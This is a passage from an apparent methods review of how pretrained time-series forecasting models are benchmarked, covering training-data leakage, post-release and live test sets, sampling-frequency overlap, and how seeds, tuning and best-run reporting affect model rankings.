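To test whether this affects the ranking, they removed Moirai-2.0 and then dropped the 10 tasks that at least one remaining model had reported. The order of the models did not change. TimesFM-2.5 gained the most, rising from a skill score of 42.2% to 43.0%, just below TiRex at 43.1%. This is good evidence that the substitution doesn't determine the order of those models. The test doesn't measure the effect of unreported overlaps or indirect leakage, because both would remain in the other 90 tasks.

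The check also leaves out Moirai-2.0, the model that the policy affects most. Chronos-Bolt's results replace Moirai-2.0's on 28 of the 100 tasks, which brings the two models' scores closer together. Their skill scores differ by 0.4 percentage points, and the whole difference comes from the other 72 tasks, where Moirai-2.0's error works out to about 1% lower on average.

Substituting Chronos-Bolt's score penalizes only models that are better than Chronos-Bolt, and weaker models can gain from it. Sundial has a lower skill score than Chronos-Bolt, so its developers could expect it to rank higher if they reported more overlap. Using the worse of the model's own score and Chronos-Bolt's would remove that incentive.

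Benchmark makers can also look for datasets that no model has trained on. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) lists three problems with this approach: undisclosed training data can still overlap with the test data, few clean datasets remain, and future models may train on the new datasets once they are public. Testing only on data recorded after a model's release avoids these problems but has other difficulties.

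### Is another sampling frequency the same data?

Reported overlap also depends on what developers must disclose. fev-bench requires them to declare a dataset only if they trained on it at the same sampling frequency. Developers who trained a model on hourly solar output can therefore report no overlap with a task that uses daily output from the same plants. Chronos's pretraining data included solar output at five-minute and hourly intervals, while fev-bench uses daily and weekly solar output. If Chronos-Bolt, which supplies the clean replacement scores, was also trained on that data, its training data included the sources of two of the tasks.

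The TiRex and TimesFM papers also treat different frequencies as separate data. Meyer and colleagues would instead count the same series at another frequency as indirect leakage. They argue that the versions remain highly correlated once they are aligned by date, and that a model good enough to recognise the overall shape of a series should recognise it at any resolution. The designs of FlowState and Moirai-MoE, a variant of Moirai, support their view, since both models use patterns that carry over between frequencies.

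Meyer and colleagues are clearly right about what information was available. Adding up 24 hourly values gives the daily total exactly, so the hourly data contains every answer in the daily test. Training on daily totals leaks much less about an hourly test, because the totals give the level of demand for each test day but not how it varied from hour to hour.

It is less clear whether a model can use that information. An input of 512 steps covers three weeks of hourly data but more than 16 months of daily data. The two inputs look very different, and the model has no indication that they describe the same plants. Neither the Madrid test nor the COVID test covers this case, because both used a single frequency.

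Researchers could settle much of the dispute by pretraining the same model with and without the hourly version of a dataset, then testing both models on the daily version. Until then, fev-bench could include a separate field for developers to report overlap at any frequency, so that readers could recalculate the ranking under either rule.

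## Tests on data recorded after the models were released

A model can't have been pretrained on data recorded after its release, so testing it on such data avoids most of the uncertainty about what its pretraining collection contained. Evaluators can wait for new data and then run the models on it, or collect forecasts before the outcomes exist. A quicker alternative is to use older data that does not appear in any known pretraining collection.

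### What each design rules out

A post-release hold-out is a test period that begins after the newest model in the comparison came out. No model can have been pretrained on its values or on related series from the same dates, which rules out both direct and indirect leakage. However, the evaluator runs the models after the outcomes are known, and could still try several context lengths and report only the best result.

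A live benchmark prevents this by setting a deadline. *TS-Arena* (2025) describes a platform where forecasts of German electricity load at 15-minute intervals must arrive between 08:00 and 08:14 UTC, before the next value appears. The platform also keeps the original version of each value, because grid operators sometimes correct their data later. A hold-out set downloaded months afterwards may contain corrections that no forecaster had at the time.

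Researchers can test models on a dataset that is new to benchmarks without waiting for later data to be recorded, but checking whether a model was trained on it depends on what the developers disclose. The dataset may also cover the same years as related series in the pretraining data.

| | Post-release hold-out | Live benchmark | New datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct leakage | Impossible | Impossible | Unlikely |
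| Indirect leakage | Impossible | Impossible | Possible |
| Choosing settings by test score | Possible | Impossible | Possible |
| Waiting time | Until enough data follow the newest release | Until each outcome arrives | None |
| Test windows | Few at first | Few at first, then growing | As many as the history allows |
| Error analysis | Immediate, on few windows | After outcomes arrive | Immediate, on many windows |

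Evaluators have to wait for new test data each time a model is released. If they add a model released last week to a year-old hold-out, they cannot guarantee that it was not trained on the test data. Moving the start date forward discards a year of test data for all the other models. A live benchmark can keep its old rounds, but a new model cannot enter them under the same conditions.

### The January 2026 hold-out

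*A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) tested 13 forecasting models on data from 1 January 2026 onwards. Four are classical methods: seasonal naive, exponential smoothing, ARIMA and Theta, which combines a long-run trend with exponential smoothing. Three are trained on each dataset: LightGBM and the neural networks LSTM and N-BEATS. The six pretrained models are two sizes of Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5, TimesFM-3 and Moirai-2.0.

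The data cover Wikipedia pageviews, weather, air quality, the Danish electricity grid and the European Central Bank's exchange rates. Anyone can download them without registering. Every model forecasts each series once, starting on 1 January. The table shows the lowest mean MASE in each class of model.

| Group | Series | Horizon | Pretrained | Classical | Neural network or LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
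| Wikipedia, daily | 500 | 14 days | 0.689, TimesFM-3 | 0.928, ARIMA | 0.870, N-BEATS |
| Wikipedia, weekly | 500 | 13 weeks | 1.073, TimesFM-3 | 1.499, Theta | 1.202, LSTM |
| Wikipedia, monthly | 500 | 8 months | 0.620, Chronos-2 | 0.746, Theta | 0.786, LSTM |
| Weather, hourly | 300 | 48 hours | 1.043, Chronos-2 | 1.191, ARIMA | 1.093, N-BEATS |
| Air quality, hourly | 379 | 48 hours | 0.895, Chronos-2 | 1.024, ARIMA | 0.903, N-BEATS |
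| Electricity, hourly | 46 | 48 hours | 1.155, Chronos-2 | 1.045, Theta | 1.227, N-BEATS |
| Exchange rates, daily | 29 | 14 days | 2.390, Chronos-2 | 2.405, seasonal naive | 2.539, N-BEATS |

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi decide the winner of each group by average rank across its series. Pretrained models win five of the seven groups. Theta ranks first on electricity, although the leading pretrained models are statistically indistinguishable from it. On exchange rates, there are no statistically significant differences among the 13 methods, which include the seasonal naive forecast.

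Three of the pretrained models' five wins are on Wikipedia pageviews, sampled at different frequencies. Their test periods also overlap, covering the first two weeks, the first 13 weeks and the first eight months of the same year. When results are counted by domain, pretrained models win three of five. The weather and air quality results are not fully independent either, because both datasets come from the same provider's atmospheric reconstructions and cover the same two days.

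The size of a model's lead depends heavily on the baseline. On weekly pageviews, TimesFM-3's error is 28% lower than Theta's, the largest gain in the study, but only 11% lower than LSTM's. Part of the 28% may arise because the classical methods could not model an annual cycle. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi set the season length for weekly data to one step because fitting ARIMA with a 52-week season used too much memory. On air quality, Chronos-2 leads ARIMA by 13% but N-BEATS by only 1%, and N-BEATS has a better average rank there than both Chronos-Bolt models.

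The single forecast date is a bigger weakness. The hourly groups cover only 1 and 2 January, and New Year's Day is a public holiday with unusual electricity use. Each model's context held at most 12 weeks of hourly history, so none included an earlier New Year's Day. Theta might not win on ordinary working days. Settling this would require forecasts from many dates rather than more series from the same two days.

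The electricity result also depends on the error measure. Under quantile loss, TimesFM-3 scores 0.294, Theta 0.298 and Chronos-2 0.300, so Theta's clear lead in MASE disappears.

Coverage, the share of actual values that fall inside the forecast range, also matters to users who need ranges. An 80% range should contain 80% of the outcomes. Averaged over the seven groups, Moirai-2.0's ranges contain 71% of outcomes and Theta's contain 89%. All six pretrained models fall below 80% on average, so a grid operator who sizes reserves from their ranges would run short more often than planned.

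### Checking the release dates

Five of the six checkpoints came out before 1 January 2026, not all six as Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi state. *TS-Arena* lists release dates from November 2024 for Chronos-Bolt to November 2025 for Moirai-2.0, with TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 in between. Google released the sixth, TimesFM-3, on 31 August 2026, the date of Jain and Sen's announcement, *TimesFM-3* (2026). That was eight months after the forecast date, when practically all the test data already existed.

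Leakage still looks unlikely. Google Research's *timesfm 3.0 pytorch* model card lists Wikipedia pageviews up to November 2023, Google search trends up to the end of 2022, most of GIFT-Eval's pretraining collection, and synthetic data as training data. All the stated cutoffs are well before 2026. But for TimesFM-3 the study relies on the developer's disclosure, and a post-release test is supposed to make that unnecessary.

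The five wins do not depend on TimesFM-3. Without it, TimesFM-2.5 has the lowest mean MASE on daily pageviews (0.695) and weekly pageviews (1.089), and Chronos-2 has the lowest in the other three groups.

### Familiarity with a domain

The Google model card also raises a problem that a later test date cannot solve. A model trained on years of pageviews has learned how they usually behave, including the sudden jumps when a page's subject is in the news. It can apply these patterns in 2026 without having seen any data from that year. Yang and colleagues' rain-gauge study could not measure this effect, because both groups of gauges recorded the same kind of data.

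Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi first tested whether properties of the series explain the gains, and found that neither strong seasonality nor irregularity does. Weather is the most seasonal group but has a middling gain, while pageviews have almost no measurable seasonality and the largest gains. Exchange rates are as irregular as pageviews but show no gain.

They then compared the six pretrained models with each other by ranking them from 1 to 6 on every series. They compared the average rank of the two TimesFM models with that of the Chronos models. TimesFM was ahead by 0.53 places on the 1,500 Wikipedia series and by 0.09 places on the 754 others. Because all six models forecast the same series, a series that is hard for all of them does not affect the difference.

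The contrast is statistically clear but small. The reported effect size of 0.13 means that TimesFM's lead is larger on a randomly chosen Wikipedia series than on a randomly chosen non-Wikipedia series about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Model age does not fully explain the pattern. The Chronos group includes two models from 2024, while the TimesFM group includes one from August 2026, but the pattern also holds between TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2, which came out a month apart. In the study's average ranks among all 13 models, TimesFM-2.5 is 0.32 places ahead of Chronos-2 on Wikipedia and 0.39 places behind on the other series.

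Sampling frequency is harder to rule out as an explanation, because all the Wikipedia series are daily, weekly or monthly, while 725 of the 754 others are hourly. The test would give the same result if TimesFM's design suited lower-frequency data. TimesFM-2.5 also ranks 0.35 places ahead of Chronos-2 on exchange rates, the only other daily group, but 29 series are too few to be conclusive. A model whose design copes well with sudden jumps would also do better on pageviews, regardless of its training data.

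Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi also do not establish how much Wikipedia data the Chronos models trained on. If those models saw pageviews too, the test only compares models with different amounts of exposure. TimesFM-2.5's lead over Chronos-2 also disappears on monthly pageviews, even though TimesFM's pretraining data included them.

The result is therefore weak evidence that familiarity helps, and Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi call it an association. Testing hourly pageviews alongside daily series from other fields would separate the effect of familiarity from that of frequency. Pretraining the same model with and without pageviews would be more convincing.

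On daily pageviews, Chronos-2's error is 21% lower than ARIMA's, and TimesFM-3's is 26% lower. Even if familiarity explains all of TimesFM-3's lead over Chronos-2, it explains only part of the gain over classical methods. Someone forecasting web traffic would have no reason to discount the extra accuracy. But familiarity matters to users whose data are unlike anything in the pretraining collection, because a ranking with many Wikipedia series could lead them to the wrong model.

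### The Nordic carbon-intensity comparison

Carbon intensity is the amount of greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity. Forecasts of it help users run flexible equipment, such as car chargers, when the grid is cleaner. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (Nicolaysen, 2026) compares 96-hour forecasts for nine electricity price zones in Norway and Sweden. The pretrained models are Chronos-2 and two sizes of Timestral, which Mistral AI released on 15 October 2026. The baselines are SARIMA, a seasonal version of ARIMA, and a LightGBM model.

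Nicolaysen preregistered the comparison, fixing the design, the analysis code and the rule for interpreting the results before running any pretrained model. The study has a test on 2025 data, a post-release hold-out with 14 daily forecasts from 16 to 29 October 2026, and a prospective log. These are the average percentage errors:

| Model | 2025, 361 forecasts per zone | October 2026, 14 forecasts per zone |
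|---|---|---|
| Timestral, 209 million parameters | 6.21% | 8.01% |
| Timestral, 5 million parameters | 6.25% | 8.42% |
| Chronos-2 | 6.40% | 8.49% |
| LightGBM | 7.35% | 9.22% |
| SARIMA | 7.56% | 9.33% |

The pretrained models have lower errors than the baselines in both periods. Their leads are statistically clear in 2025. However, leakage remains possible, because most of that year came before Chronos-2's release and Mistral AI has not disclosed Timestral's training data. On the hold-out, Nicolaysen reports all six comparisons with the baselines as "not determined".

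This verdict follows from the preregistered rule, which disregards any hold-out difference smaller than the minimum detectable effect. This is the true difference that the test would have an 80% chance of detecting:

$$\mathrm{MDE}=\frac{t_{0.975}+t_{0.80}}{c}\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n}} .$$

Here $n$ is the number of forecasts, $\sigma^2$ measures how much the difference between two models varies, and $c$ corrects for the small sample. The two $t$ values set the significance level and the chance of detection. With $n=14$, $\sigma^2=7.65$, $c=0.75$ and $t$ values that add up to 3.03, the result is 2.99 percentage points. The observed differences are smaller, between 0.73 and 1.33 points.

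The threshold may be too strict, because Nicolaysen estimated $\sigma^2$ from the difference between SARIMA and LightGBM in 2025, and the pretrained models' leads over LightGBM varied much less on the hold-out. Four of the six differences have p-values below 0.05. But the 14 forecasts overlap and cover only 17 days, so a single spell of unusual weather could affect most of them. By the same formula, about 70 daily forecasts would be enough to detect a difference of one point.

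The hold-out was so short because the test included Timestral. Chronos-2 has been public since October 2025, so a test of Chronos-2 alone could have used almost a year of data.

Some of the hold-out data is also uninformative. In one Norwegian zone the carbon intensity stayed at 24 grams throughout, so every model except LightGBM had zero error. In another, the procedure filled in 54.5% of the hourly values. The leads were slightly larger, between 0.98 and 1.66 points, in the six zones with no filled values.

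The baselines also had a disadvantage because their training data stopped a year before each test period, while the pretrained models took the latest 8,192 hours, or about 11 months, as input. Retraining SARIMA or LightGBM every month might narrow the gap.

Chronos-2's 80% forecast ranges contained 81% of the actual Nordic values, compared with 65% for Danish electricity in the January hold-out. The constant zone may have raised the Nordic figure, but the difference is a reason to check coverage on one's own data.

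The prospective log has no results yet. Each day a scheduled program forecasts the 96 hours from midnight UTC and adds a timestamp that outsiders can verify. It runs a few hours after midnight, when most of the outcomes are still unknown. If the program fails, that day stays missing, so nobody can fill it in later with a better forecast. Nicolaysen will analyse the log with the same code but has not set a date.

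### TS-Arena and Impermanent

TS-Arena started with 186 energy series from Germany, Finland and the United States. Models forecast one day ahead at 15-minute intervals or three days ahead at hourly intervals, always from 1,000 past values.

The published results for 2025 come from a simulation of the live process, in which the platform's developers included each model only from its release date onward. This prevents leakage, but they made the forecasts after the outcomes had been recorded.

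The simulation covers more than 5,000 rounds and 3.9 million forecast values. TS-Arena gives models Elo scores based on which had the lower error in each round they shared. Chronos-2 leads with 1,289, followed by TiRex with 1,270 and Moirai-2.0 with 1,263, but these gaps are much smaller than the uncertainty intervals of roughly 90 points either way. The seasonal naive forecast scores 922, above both versions of VisionTS++, a pretrained model that treats series as images.

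TS-Arena's developers left out power generation from coal and gas because those series stay at zero for long periods and then jump with the weather and demand. Without covariates, models forecast them very badly. The scores therefore cover the more predictable part of the energy system.

TS-Arena's *Models* page lists only four simple baselines alongside the pretrained models, with no ARIMA, LightGBM or network trained on the data. The platform can therefore rank pretrained models, but its results don't show whether a utility should replace a model it has trained itself. TS-Arena now ranks a model only after it has four weeks of results and complete forecasts for at least half of the tasks, so a new model can't top the table after a few lucky days.

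*Impermanent* (Garza, Rosillo and colleagues, 2026) tests forecasts of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Models forecast the number of code uploads, reported issues, proposed changes and new stars for 400 popular projects. These counts can jump when a project releases a new version.

In results up to 12 February 2026, the four pretrained models rank above all the statistical models. Scores are scaled so that a model that always forecasts zero scores 1. TimesFM-2.5 has the lowest median MASE, at 0.609, but its median CRPS is 1.055 and Chronos-2's is 2.341. Taken at face value, every model's forecast ranges were typically worse than a constant forecast of zero, so even the top-ranked model's forecasts may not be useful.

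Those results come from only a few forecast dates for each sampling frequency, and some of those dates are before the benchmark launched. The first monthly forecast starts on 1 October 2025, more than two weeks before Chronos-2 came out, so Garza and colleagues must have run Chronos-2 on it retrospectively. Forecasts submitted since the launch will be better evidence as they accumulate.

### TIME and TempusBench

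*It's TIME* offers far more test data because its makers did not have to wait for new data to be recorded. It has 50 datasets, 98 tasks and, according to *TS-ICL* (2026), about 110,000 test windows. The makers call the datasets "fresh", meaning that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used them. Fresh datasets can still contain old recordings, so the makers' claim that the benchmark is free from leakage is too strong.

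A fixed test set allows a more detailed error analysis. TIME sorted the series by properties such as trend, seasonality and stability, and compared the models on each type. Chronos-2 did best on series whose average level and variability stay stable, while TimesFM-2.5 did best on series where they change. Plots of individual forecasts also showed that models often draw a nearly flat line through volatile data. One TimesFM-2.5 forecast had a good MASE of 0.662 but missed every spike, so it would be of little use to someone who needs to prepare for them.

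The makers removed series that were almost constant or that a statistical test classed as pure noise. This makes sense for comparing forecasting skill, but it leaves out series where a user would learn that no model helps. The published comparison covers 12 pretrained models, and its only baseline is the seasonal naive forecast.

Three model families have led TIME since February 2026. Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and TiRex had the lowest errors in the original paper. In May, *Toto 2.0* (2026) reported that versions of its model took the top three places, with Chronos-2 fourth by CRPS rank. In August, Jain and Sen reported first place for TimesFM-3. Both later results came from the winning model's developers, and both models were released after TIME's data became public. TimesFM-3's published list of pretraining data does not include TIME.

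*TempusBench* also uses new datasets and adds a common tuning procedure for all models, partly to address what it describes as unfair treatment of models such as XGBoost in earlier comparisons. This would supply the dataset-trained baselines missing from TIME. The workshop abstract gives no scores.

### Comparing new scores with old ones

A difference between a model's scores on old and new data can reflect how hard each period is to forecast, so it isn't a reliable measure of leakage. In the Nordic study, the smaller Timestral's error rose from 6.25% in 2025 to 8.42% in October 2026. SARIMA's error also rose, from 7.56% to 9.33%, and SARIMA had no pretraining data that could leak, so the newer period was harder to forecast.

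New data can also be easier to forecast. In the zone where carbon intensity stayed constant, SARIMA's error fell from 0.72% to zero. A before-and-after comparison there would make the models appear to have improved.

The same problem affects averages within a live benchmark. In TS-Arena's 2025 results, Chronos-2 has a mean MASE of 0.732 and the base version of Chronos-Bolt has 0.723, so the older model appears slightly better. However, Chronos-2's average covers only the weeks after its release in October, while Chronos-Bolt's covers the whole year. The Elo scores, which compare each pair of models only on the rounds they share, put Chronos-2 ahead by 75 points.

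Nicolaysen tried to allow for difficulty by comparing leads instead of errors. The smaller Timestral's lead over SARIMA was 1.31 points in 2025 and 0.92 points on the hold-out, a fall of 0.39. None of the six comparisons passed the preregistered threshold for possible leakage. Even a clear fall would be ambiguous, because a lead can change with the conditions. If a harder month raised every model's error by 20%, a lead of 1.31 points would grow to 1.57 without any leakage, and that growth could hide a real loss of advantage.

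Ranking models on the same new series avoids this problem because the difficulty is the same for every model. To measure leakage, researchers need to keep the test series the same and change the pretraining data, as in the experiments that retrained a model with and without the overlapping data.

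## Seeds and other sources of variation

Even in a fair test, where two models forecast the same new series, their ranking can change if an evaluator retrains one of them, starts the forecasts on other dates or adds another dataset. To interpret a gap between their scores, a reader needs to know how much such changes would move each score.

### Where variation comes from

Neural network training usually starts from random parameters and shuffles the training windows. It may also switch off random parts of the network at each update. The seed is the number that fixes these random choices, so two runs with the same data and settings but different seeds end with different parameters and forecasts. Seeds are one of several sources of variation, and different sources affect different models.

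| Source of variation | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Neural network trained on the dataset | ARIMA or exponential smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | Fixed in the checkpoint | Fixed in the checkpoint | None | None |
| Training or fine-tuning seed | None | Yes | Yes | None |
| Tuning search | Usually none | Yes | Yes | Usually none |
| Sampled forecasts | Some models | Some models | Some models | Rarely |
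| Test windows, series and datasets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A tuning search often tries random combinations of settings, so repeating it can give a different learning rate or network size. Forecasts from models such as Moirai can also differ between runs, because these models produce a probability distribution and draw random values from it. Chronos-Bolt calculates its quantiles directly, so it gives the same forecast every time.

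The choice of series matters most for networks that train on many series at once. Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque (2026), in *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting*, withheld a random 30% of the series from training on 11 datasets, to imitate a business that adds products after training. They warn that a single random split of the series can be unrepresentative, and say that averaging over several splits gives a steadier estimate. When they chose between ten network designs, validating on held-out series led to better final forecasts, while validating on later dates of the same series gave slightly better estimates of the error.

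Some differences between models are not due to chance. The position paper *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* argues that researchers overlook important design differences when they compare architectures, often treating them as implementation details. Running more seeds would not reveal this problem, because every run would repeat the same difference.

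### Why a deterministic forecast is still uncertain

On daily US births, Jerome and Simon report a MASE of 1.645 for zero-shot Chronos-Bolt and 1.652 for ARIMA. Both methods are deterministic, so anyone who reruns the comparison will get the same gap of 0.007. But this repeatability gives no information about how either model would do next year. The comparison covers at most five 30-day windows, and ARIMA might well do better than Chronos-Bolt on five others.

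Variation between windows can be much larger than the gap between two models. In Nicolaysen's Nordic study, the average errors of SARIMA and LightGBM in 2025 differed by only 0.2 percentage points. Nicolaysen estimated a variance of 7.65 for their difference, which is a standard deviation of about 2.8 points.

Zero-shot models that sample their forecasts also vary somewhat from seed to seed. Jerome and Simon found the largest variation on M4-Daily, where the small version of Moirai had an average MASE of 0.558 across three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.024. They count this as a zero-shot win over ARIMA, which had a MASE of 0.563. The standard error of a three-seed average is $0.024/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.014, so sampling noise alone could explain the lead of 0.005.

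### One checkpoint or the recipe behind it

Everyone who downloads a given version of Chronos-2 gets the same parameters. A retailer deciding whether to use it therefore needs to test only the released checkpoint and can ignore how a second pretraining run might have turned out.

A claim that one architecture or pretraining collection is better than another needs more evidence than the ranking of one checkpoint from each. A checkpoint is only one outcome of its architecture, data and training procedure, and pretraining again with a different seed would produce another, which might rank higher or lower. Fine-tuning the released checkpoint with ten seeds does not measure this variation, because all ten runs start from the same pretrained parameters.

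Meyer and colleagues' experiment on the COVID stock market crash gives some idea of how much the choice of seed can matter. The leaking model had the lower error with eight of the ten seeds, so a study with one seed would have had about a one in five chance of reaching the opposite conclusion. The published interval implies that the difference between paired runs had a standard deviation of about 32, larger than the average difference of 27. A large model pretrained on billions of values may vary much less, but testing this would require more than one checkpoint.

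The same caution applies to comparing the original Moirai with the version that Salesforce AI Research retrained without overlapping data. Each collection has one checkpoint of each size, so part of the gap could come from variation between pretraining runs. Repeating pretraining at full size takes a lot of compute, but developers could do it for a small version and publish the spread in results.

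### Measured seed effects

Jerome and Simon ran every configuration with three seeds. These are the resulting standard deviations in MASE:

| Setting | Average | Largest reported |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, best model for each dataset | 0.004 | 0.024 |
| LoRA on 2% or 5% of the training data | 0.058 | 0.97 |
| LoRA on all the training data | 0.066 | – |
| Full fine-tuning on 2% or 5% | 0.095 | – |

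The median for zero-shot models is zero because Chronos-Bolt is the best zero-shot model on 20 of the 30 datasets. The LoRA figures are probably due in part to the study's very short training recipe, and using more windows per update might give steadier results.

In the study, LoRA beat zero-shot on 16 of 30 datasets, which is close to what tossing a coin would produce. Seed variation is unlikely to explain LoRA's loss on M4-Weekly, where MASE increased by 0.263, about seven times the standard error of a three-seed average at the typical standard deviation of 0.066.

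Networks trained on a single dataset also vary across seeds. *Rethinking Time Series Tokenization from a Frequency Perspective* (Tian, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports mean squared errors, with their spread across seeds, for four methods on the seven core long-horizon datasets. The spreads range from 0.003 to 0.009, or roughly 1% to 4% of the error. The table below compares the paper's own method, TimeFT, with its closest competitor, TimeMosaic. The last column is calculated from the published figures, treating the spreads as standard deviations and the runs as independent and normally distributed.

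| Dataset | TimeFT | TimeMosaic | Chance that one run of each reverses the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTm1 | 0.348 ± 0.005 | 0.360 ± 0.004 | 3% |
| ETTm2 | 0.255 ± 0.003 | 0.256 ± 0.003 | 41% |
| ETTh1 | 0.417 ± 0.006 | 0.412 ± 0.005 | 26% |
| ETTh2 | 0.358 ± 0.004 | 0.363 ± 0.003 | 16% |
| Weather | 0.232 ± 0.003 | 0.228 ± 0.004 | 21% |
| Electricity | 0.165 ± 0.004 | 0.170 ± 0.003 | 16% |
| Traffic | 0.420 ± 0.008 | 0.434 ± 0.006 | 8% |

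On ETTm2, ranking the methods from a single run of each would be little better than guessing. The seed table doesn't report the number of seeds, so readers cannot calculate how precise the averages are.

A second seed can also reverse the apparent effect of a training method. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) added simulated sensor faults, such as noise and missing readings, to the inputs of forecasting models on four datasets. They repeated the training and the tuning search with three seeds. The leading architectures stayed the same, though some of the rankings changed. Fault augmentation, which trains models on artificially corrupted data to make them more robust, consistently reduced the damage from faults on Traffic, but on the air quality and wind turbine datasets it helped with some seeds and hurt with others. Chronos-2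 used the same parameters throughout, so the repetitions measured variation only in the other models.

### How many seeds are enough?

The answer depends on whether the claim is about one dataset or many. Suppose a LoRA model beats a deterministic zero-shot model by 0.02 MASE on one dataset, and the LoRA model's standard deviation across seeds is 0.066. A common rule of thumb asks for a gap of at least two standard errors. With $s$ seeds, that requires

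$$\frac{2\times 0.066}{\sqrt{s}}\le 0.02, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s\ge\left(\frac{2\times 0.066}{0.02}\right)^2=43.6 .$$

The evaluator therefore needs 44 seeds. With the usual three, the standard error is 0.038, nearly twice the 0.02 gap. If the competitor has the same seed variation, each model needs 88 runs. Even with 44 seeds, the evaluator would miss a true gap of 0.02 about half the time, since the measured gap would fall below 0.02 as often as above it. The comparison would also apply only to the test windows used.

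The calculation looks very different for an average over many tasks. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the true gap between two models from one task to the next, $\sigma$ the standard deviation across seeds and $N$ the number of tasks. If the tasks are independent, the standard error of the average gap is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2+\sigma^2/s}{N}} .$$

With 100 tasks, $\sigma=0.066$ and, for illustration, $\tau=0.15$, one seed per task gives a standard error of 0.0164, three seeds give 0.0155, and an unlimited number give 0.0150. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from differences between tasks. An evaluator with enough computing time for 300 training runs could instead train once on each of 300 tasks and reduce the standard error to 0.0095, provided the extra tasks are not near copies of the first 100.

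This result applies to claims about similar tasks outside the benchmark. For claims about these 100 tasks alone, $\tau$ drops out and extra seeds are much more useful, because using three seeds instead of one reduces the seed standard error from 0.0066 to 0.0038.

The formula also assumes that each task has its own random runs. This holds for fine-tuning, but a zero-shot model uses the same checkpoint on every task, so an unusually good pretraining run can improve all its scores together. If repeating the pretraining typically shifted a model's average MASE by 0.01, the standard error for a claim about the pretraining recipe would be about 0.018 with 100 tasks, and adding more tasks could never bring it below 0.01.

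### Five leading networks under equal conditions

The papers that introduced PatchTST, TimeMixer and TimeXer each reported that the new network had the lowest squared error in more than 80% of comparisons. *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand et al., 2025) tested whether such leads hold under equal conditions. It gave all three networks, as well as DLinear and iTransformer, the same search budget of 40 trials, then trained the chosen settings with three seeds. The comparison covered 14 datasets at four horizons and involved training more than 3,500 networks.

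The table gives each network's average rank over the 14 datasets. With five networks, a rank of 3 is exactly average.

| Network | Absolute error, mean of seeds | Absolute error, best seed | Squared error, mean of seeds | Squared error, best seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 3.07 | 3.29 | 3.21 | 3.43 |
| PatchTST | 3.14 | 3.07 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| iTransformer | 2.86 | 3.07 | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| TimeMixer | 2.93 | 2.64 | 3.00 | 2.93 |
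| TimeXer | 3.00 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 3.00 |

All the networks are close to 3 on the seed averages. iTransformer has the lowest absolute error when the score is the mean of three runs, but TimeMixer has the lowest when the score is the best of the three.

Other choices, such as which datasets to include, change the results much more. Averaged over all 14 datasets, iTransformer's squared error is 0.57, compared with 0.71 for TimeXer and 0.74 for PatchTST. Most of this lead comes from MotorImagery, a set of brain recordings on which iTransformer's error is less than half that of any other network. Without that dataset, iTransformer's error is 0.48 and the other networks, excluding TimeMixer, have errors between 0.49 and 0.51.

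Removing one forecast horizon can also change which model ranks first. On six of the datasets, TimeXer has the lowest average squared error when either the 96-step or the 192-step forecasts are removed, DLinear when the 336-step forecasts are removed, and iTransformer when the 720-step forecasts are removed. DLinear's first place depends on the exchange-rate dataset, where its error is about twice that of the other networks at 336 steps but less than half of theirs at 720.

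Tuning can matter far more than seeds. For 96-step forecasts on Weather, DLinear's squared error is 0.198 with standard settings and 0.168 after a hyperparameter search, a 15% reduction. Across the three seeds, the mean and the best result agree to four decimal places. Running ten more seeds with the standard settings would have made the error estimate more precise but left the model badly tuned.

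Brigato and colleagues then added a sixth network, iPatch, which combines ideas from iTransformer and PatchTST. It had the best average rank of the six, 3.07. They used a Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differed by more than chance would produce. The p-value was 0.95, so the ranks give no evidence that any of the six is better overall. The test could have missed real differences, because 14 datasets are too few to detect small ones and ranks ignore the size of a lead. iTransformer's result on MotorImagery is still relevant to someone who forecasts brain recordings.

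Their one positive finding is weaker than they suggest. iPatch beat iTransformer on 11 of the 14 datasets, which they report as significant with a p-value of 0.05, but an exact two-sided calculation gives 0.057. They also compared 15 pairs of networks. If all six networks were equally good, about one of the 15 pairs would be expected to show a result this lopsided by chance.

An expanded version, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2026), covers eight networks and reaches the same general conclusion. The evidence concerns only networks trained on each dataset, as the word "Supervised" in the new title indicates. It does not show that pretrained models are all equally good.

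### Reporting the best of several runs

Reporting the best of three seeds, like choosing the best of three context lengths by test error, lowers the reported error by about 0.85 standard deviations on average, an advantage that a deterministic competitor doesn't get. With the LoRA standard deviation of 0.066, this advantage is about 0.056 MASE for three seeds and would be about 0.10 for ten.

Reporting only the best run can also hide complete failures. In the experiments by Brigato and colleagues, TimeMixer's best squared error for 336-step exchange rate forecasts was 1.58, but its average over three seeds was 134,815, so at least one run had gone badly wrong. The average squared error was more than three times the best in only three of the 280 combinations of network, dataset and horizon, but these cases matter to a user who trains only once. The other two were PatchTST on Beijing air quality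 and TimeXer on benzene concentrations, both at 96 steps.

Brigato and colleagues also repeated the tuning search for some of the networks. Most results barely changed, but those for the same two combinations changed more. The differences shrank when they compared only the best runs. The likely cause is an occasional failed training run rather than an unstable search.

Training several networks and keeping one is reasonable if the choice uses validation data, since a company can do the same before deployment. The fair score is then the test error of the chosen network. Another option is to combine the networks' forecasts, which Windmann and colleagues found was the most consistent way to reduce error. On their four datasets, it lowered the average squared error on clean data by 0.005 to 0.017. In either case, the reported computing time should include all the networks.

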